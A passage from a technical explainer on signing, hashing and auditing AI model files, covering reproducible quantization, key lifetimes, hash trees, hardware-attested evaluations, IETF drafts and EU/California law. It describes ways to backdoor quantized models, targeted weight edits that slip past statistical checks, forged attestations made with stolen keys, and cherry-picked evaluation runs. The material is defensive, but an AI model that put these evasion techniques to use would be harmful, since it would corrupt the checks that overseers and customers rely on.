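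They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. The published information was enough to rebuild only one. After they added the exact recipe and the compiler's rounding setting, seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the originals bit for bit on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs and servers. Five matched on Arm processors. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the quantizing program, whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set.

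Calibration data was harder to reproduce. The researchers recomputed it for one model from the same text and weights, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by about 0.005%, but using the recomputed data changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration file and include its hash in the signed statement.

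One compiler setting solves the rounding problem. At a recent version, it made all four tested quantization types identical across the two test platforms. It raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The setting was still not the default in September 2026.

A dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file as easily as a genuine one. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign all the inputs instead of the finished file, and that independent parties rebuild the file and publish their results in a transparency log. This helps greatly after a key leak. A thief with the quantizer's key can sign a statement that an altered file came from the genuine weights, but anyone who repeats the calculation will get a hash that doesn't match the altered file's.

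Checks that need less computation are much weaker. A verifier could rebuild a random sample of blocks, but checking 10% of them gives a 10% chance of catching an attacker who alters only one. A verifier could also accept small differences as rounding noise. Liu and Tsai found that about two million small, evenly scattered changes could go undetected in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights. A targeted attack that made only small changes to a single word's entry passed all their statistical tests, and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

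An exact match still doesn't make the quantized model safe. Earlier research showed that a developer can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. An honest quantizer would then produce the harmful file, and every rebuild would match it, so the laboratory has to test the file that customers will run.

### The cost of hashing

Each new variant needs a new hash, and large models take a while to hash. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and fills 8.6 gigabytes, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Signing the hash took about 9 milliseconds.

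Sentry hashes a model's weights on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It splits the weights into blocks, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the results in a hash tree. The best version was between 11 and 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. The 269-fold speed-up was with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which most model signatures use, the speed-up on the main test machine was at most about 30-fold, partly because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256.

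Gan and Ghodsi tested nothing larger than GPT2-XL. If time grows in proportion to size, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 25 minutes at the slowest rate they measured. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives two rough estimates, neither of them measured. The first, several minutes for 100 gigabytes, is consistent with that rate. The second, 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 variants of 50 gigabytes each, is lower than the 250 hours it would take at three minutes per 100 gigabytes.

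Hashing the weights on the GPU, where they will run, is also more secure. If the main processor checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker could change them in between. Spoczynski and Melara's hash tree also saves work when only part of a model changes, because they can reuse the hashes of the unchanged parts. This doesn't help when training changes every weight.

Sentry copies the signing key into the GPU's memory so that it can sign there too. This seems unwise for a release key, since it saves milliseconds but takes the key out of protected hardware. The laboratory could instead compute the hash on the GPU and send only the 32-byte result to its hardware security module to sign.

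### 780 signatures a year

Suppose the laboratory produces a new checkpoint every two weeks, or 26 a year. It turns each one into ten variants, such as different levels of quantization and versions for different customers. Each variant needs a manifest, an evaluation report and a safety attestation:

26 × 10 × 3 = 780 signatures

If each variant fills 500 gigabytes, hashing all 260 would take one ordinary processor about 109 hours, spread over the year. Making the 780 signatures would take about seven seconds. Human approval is the bottleneck, because three approvers who each spend ten minutes on every statement would need 390 hours a year in total.

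Expiry dates also increase the number of signatures needed. If each safety attestation lasts 90 days and each variant stays in service for a year, every attestation needs three renewals, which adds 780 signatures in total.

Letting the release system sign everything removes the delay, but it also lets anyone who takes over the system sign as the laboratory. Attackers used TanStack's release system this way. If people approve each statement instead, they may stop reading what they approve. An approver who faces 30 similar statements every second Monday may approve a thirty-first without noticing that it doesn't belong.

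Some of the work is safe to automate. A program can check more reliably than a person that a manifest matches the files, or that a quantized variant matches an independent rebuild. Deciding whether a set of test results justifies a safety claim takes judgement, so approvers should spend their time on that.

### A key per release, per week or per year

Shorter-lived keys put fewer statements at risk but give the laboratory more keys to track. This comparison assumes that the laboratory signs the 30 statements for each checkpoint in one day and erases each key when its period ends. It also assumes that a thief copies one key and then loses access, and that the laboratory discovers the theft 21 days later. The counts include only genuine statements, because the thief can forge any number of false ones.

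| | Key per release | Key per week | Key per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New keys each year | 26 | 52 | 1 |
| Time each key exists | 1 day | 7 days | 365 days |
| Genuine statements in doubt, without timestamps | 30 | Up to 30 | Up to 780 |
| Genuine statements in doubt, with timestamps | Up to 30 | Up to 30 | 30 or 60 |
| Public keys to keep after ten years | 260 | 520 | 10 |

A yearly key is a bad choice without timestamps, because a theft in December can discredit a whole year of safety reports. Timestamps nearly eliminate the difference between the three options, so a laboratory that already timestamps everything gains much less from frequent key changes than one would expect from the number of statements per key.

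A weekly key has no advantage over a release key here. All 30 signatures fall in the same week, so stealing the weekly key does as much damage as stealing the release key, and the weekly key exists for seven days instead of one. Weekly keys would make more sense for a laboratory that signs a few statements every day.

Every additional key needs a certificate or other record connecting it to the laboratory, and that record must last as long as the statements do. Losing one record makes 30 genuine statements impossible to verify. An evolving key avoids the long list of records because its public key never changes. Someone who steals the key that certifies the others can create new certified keys, whichever period the laboratory chooses.

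Using a new key for each release suits this laboratory best, since the approvers have to meet for each release anyway. They can create the key, sign the statements, obtain the timestamps and erase the key in one session. Renewals, withdrawals and late findings come after that key is erased, so they must be signed with a separate key, which readers should accept only for those purposes.

### One signature for many variants

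The laboratory could also put the 30 statements for a checkpoint in a hash tree and sign only the root, which reduces the number of signatures from 780 to 26. Each statement must then be distributed with an inclusion proof of at most five hashes, or 160 bytes.

However, one signature now covers 30 statements. A thief who gets a single request past the signing service can obtain a signature on a tree of a thousand forged statements, and a monitor that counts signatures will record only one. The log should therefore contain the hash and subject of every statement as well as the root of the tree. It must also be possible to withdraw a single statement, so that an error in one variant's report doesn't cancel the other 29.

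A reasonable division is to sign one root for the manifests and routine test results of each checkpoint, and have people approve a separate safety attestation for the checkpoint itself. That makes 52 signatures a year. The variants' safety attestations can go in the tree if they follow rules the approvers set beforehand, such as a minimum score on a named test. The approvers should review each variant that misses the minimum individually.

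### Evaluations signed inside secure hardware

Automated signing would be less worrying if a machine could prove that it ran the test it reports. A trusted execution environment comes close. It is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The hardware can sign a statement, called a remote attestation, that identifies the software it loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a model when the developer won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the questions:

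1. The secure environment starts from a published software image and creates a key pair for encryption. The hardware attests to the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The environment decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test in an isolated compartment and produces one overall result.
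4. The hardware signs a statement that binds the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the result. The environment publishes it in a transparency log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in a similar environment, the hardware confirms that the weights have the hash from the audit.

This gives the customer of a closed model evidence that the model answering is the one that was tested, which a signed report alone can't provide. The evidence covers only the weights, so the laboratory would still have to include the filters and system prompt in what the hardware measures.

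The prototype ran a 4-bit quantized version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's secure environments, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. The quantized model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on a GPU, though differences in context length also contributed to the gap. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an audit of the quantized model can replace an audit of the full one, but the gap is a reason to test both.

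Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the secure environment and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. Most of that ratio comes from using an ordinary processor, which cost $2.61 even without the protection. The secure environment processed 1.84 tokens per second, so a test of 10 million tokens would take about 63 days on one machine. With a new checkpoint every two weeks, the laboratory would need five machines to keep up with a single variant. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps 5 times with GPUs that support secure environments, but they haven't built that version.

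A thief with the laboratory's signing key can't forge these results, because the hardware maker's system, here Amazon's, signs them with its own key. Someone who stole that key could sign a perfect score for any model from any laboratory without running a test. Flaws in the secure hardware can have a similar effect, and researchers have found several in such products. Running the audit on hardware from two makers would protect the result if readers required both signatures, but the weights and questions could then leak from either system.

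The published protocols lack key replacement and protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge a real system would need. The protocols are also vulnerable to selective reporting. The prototype's answers involved some randomness, so a laboratory could run the same test several times and get different results. Whoever controls the machine's network connection could then block the poor results and let only the best one reach the log. To prevent this, the auditor could register each planned run in advance and treat a missing result as a failure.

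### Lifecycle proposals after a key leak

Two proposals from 2026 would extend signed claims to cover a model's whole life. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a gate that a company places in front of its training and deployment systems. Each model arrives with signed claims about its data, code, training settings, file format and security scans, all tied to the model's hash. The gate checks the claims and scans the files, then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records the decision. The four-page position paper contains a plan for experiments but no results.

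It doesn't discuss a stolen signing key. A forged claim with a valid signature would pass the signature check. The gate's scan might still find malware in the files, but it wouldn't detect a made-up safety result. The company could use the decision records to find and quarantine every model it had admitted based on a signature from the stolen key.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and would have the provider sign every answer the model gives. A chain of hashes would connect each answer to the deployment, the weights and the training data. The proposal is an individual's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026. It is not a standard, and that version was due to expire on 2 October.

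The draft has three levels of keys. A root key lasts for years and signs model keys, which last for months and sign statements about weights and deployments. Keys for signing answers last for days or weeks. If an answer-signing key is stolen, the provider revokes it by removing it from its public list, and customers must reject everything signed with it, including genuine answers from before the theft. That may not matter for a chat reply, but someone who needs the answer as evidence would have to rely on a timestamp.

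Sharif gives no comparable procedure for model keys, which sign the statements most like a safety attestation. He acknowledges that a thief with the root key could forge the entire chain, and relies on hardware modules and ceremonies with several people to prevent that. The draft mentions trusted timestamps as a remedy for false dates, but its verification steps don't require them. Its record of quantization omits the calibration data. A small targeted change like the one Liu and Tsai tested could also evade its check on the size of the errors in each layer.

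A laboratory could also prepare evidence that eventually depends on no key. It would include the hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's public identifier, record complete transcripts of its safety tests inside secure hardware, and leave an identical copy of the system with an independent party. That party would publish the copy under conditions fixed in advance, for example once openly available models had overtaken it in every area of risk. Anyone could then hash the published copy, repeat the tests and compare the transcripts.

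Readers who had saved the identifier before a theft could ignore anything the thief signed afterwards. But they might wait years for the copy, and until then the transcripts would depend on the hardware maker's key. Repeating the tests exactly also requires software that gives the same output every time, and the rounding differences in quantization show how easily two machines can produce different results.

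### Legal requirements

Ristea and Mavroudis summarise two laws that cover frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, training and data governance. If the model poses systemic risk, they must also assess risks and demonstrate compliance through continuing audits. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB-53) requires developers to assess systemic risks, show that they followed safety standards, and disclose and justify any "substantial modification".

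Their summary mentions no duty to sign a safety report digitally or to keep one for a set number of years. But it gives each law only a few sentences and leaves out the EU's code of practice, so such duties may exist. Sharif matches his signatures to four articles of the AI Act, including those on record-keeping and cybersecurity. His matches show where signatures might help a company comply, but they don't show that the articles require signatures.

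For the report to be verifiable years later, the laboratory has to keep it along with the manifest, the setup file, the test code and questions, the public keys and certificates, and the timestamps and log receipts. Repeating the test also requires the checkpoint. At 500 gigabytes each, 26 checkpoints a year take up 13 terabytes, while all 260 variants would take up 130 terabytes. If the laboratory records the recipe, environment and calibration file for each quantized variant, it can delete the variant and rebuild it when someone asks.
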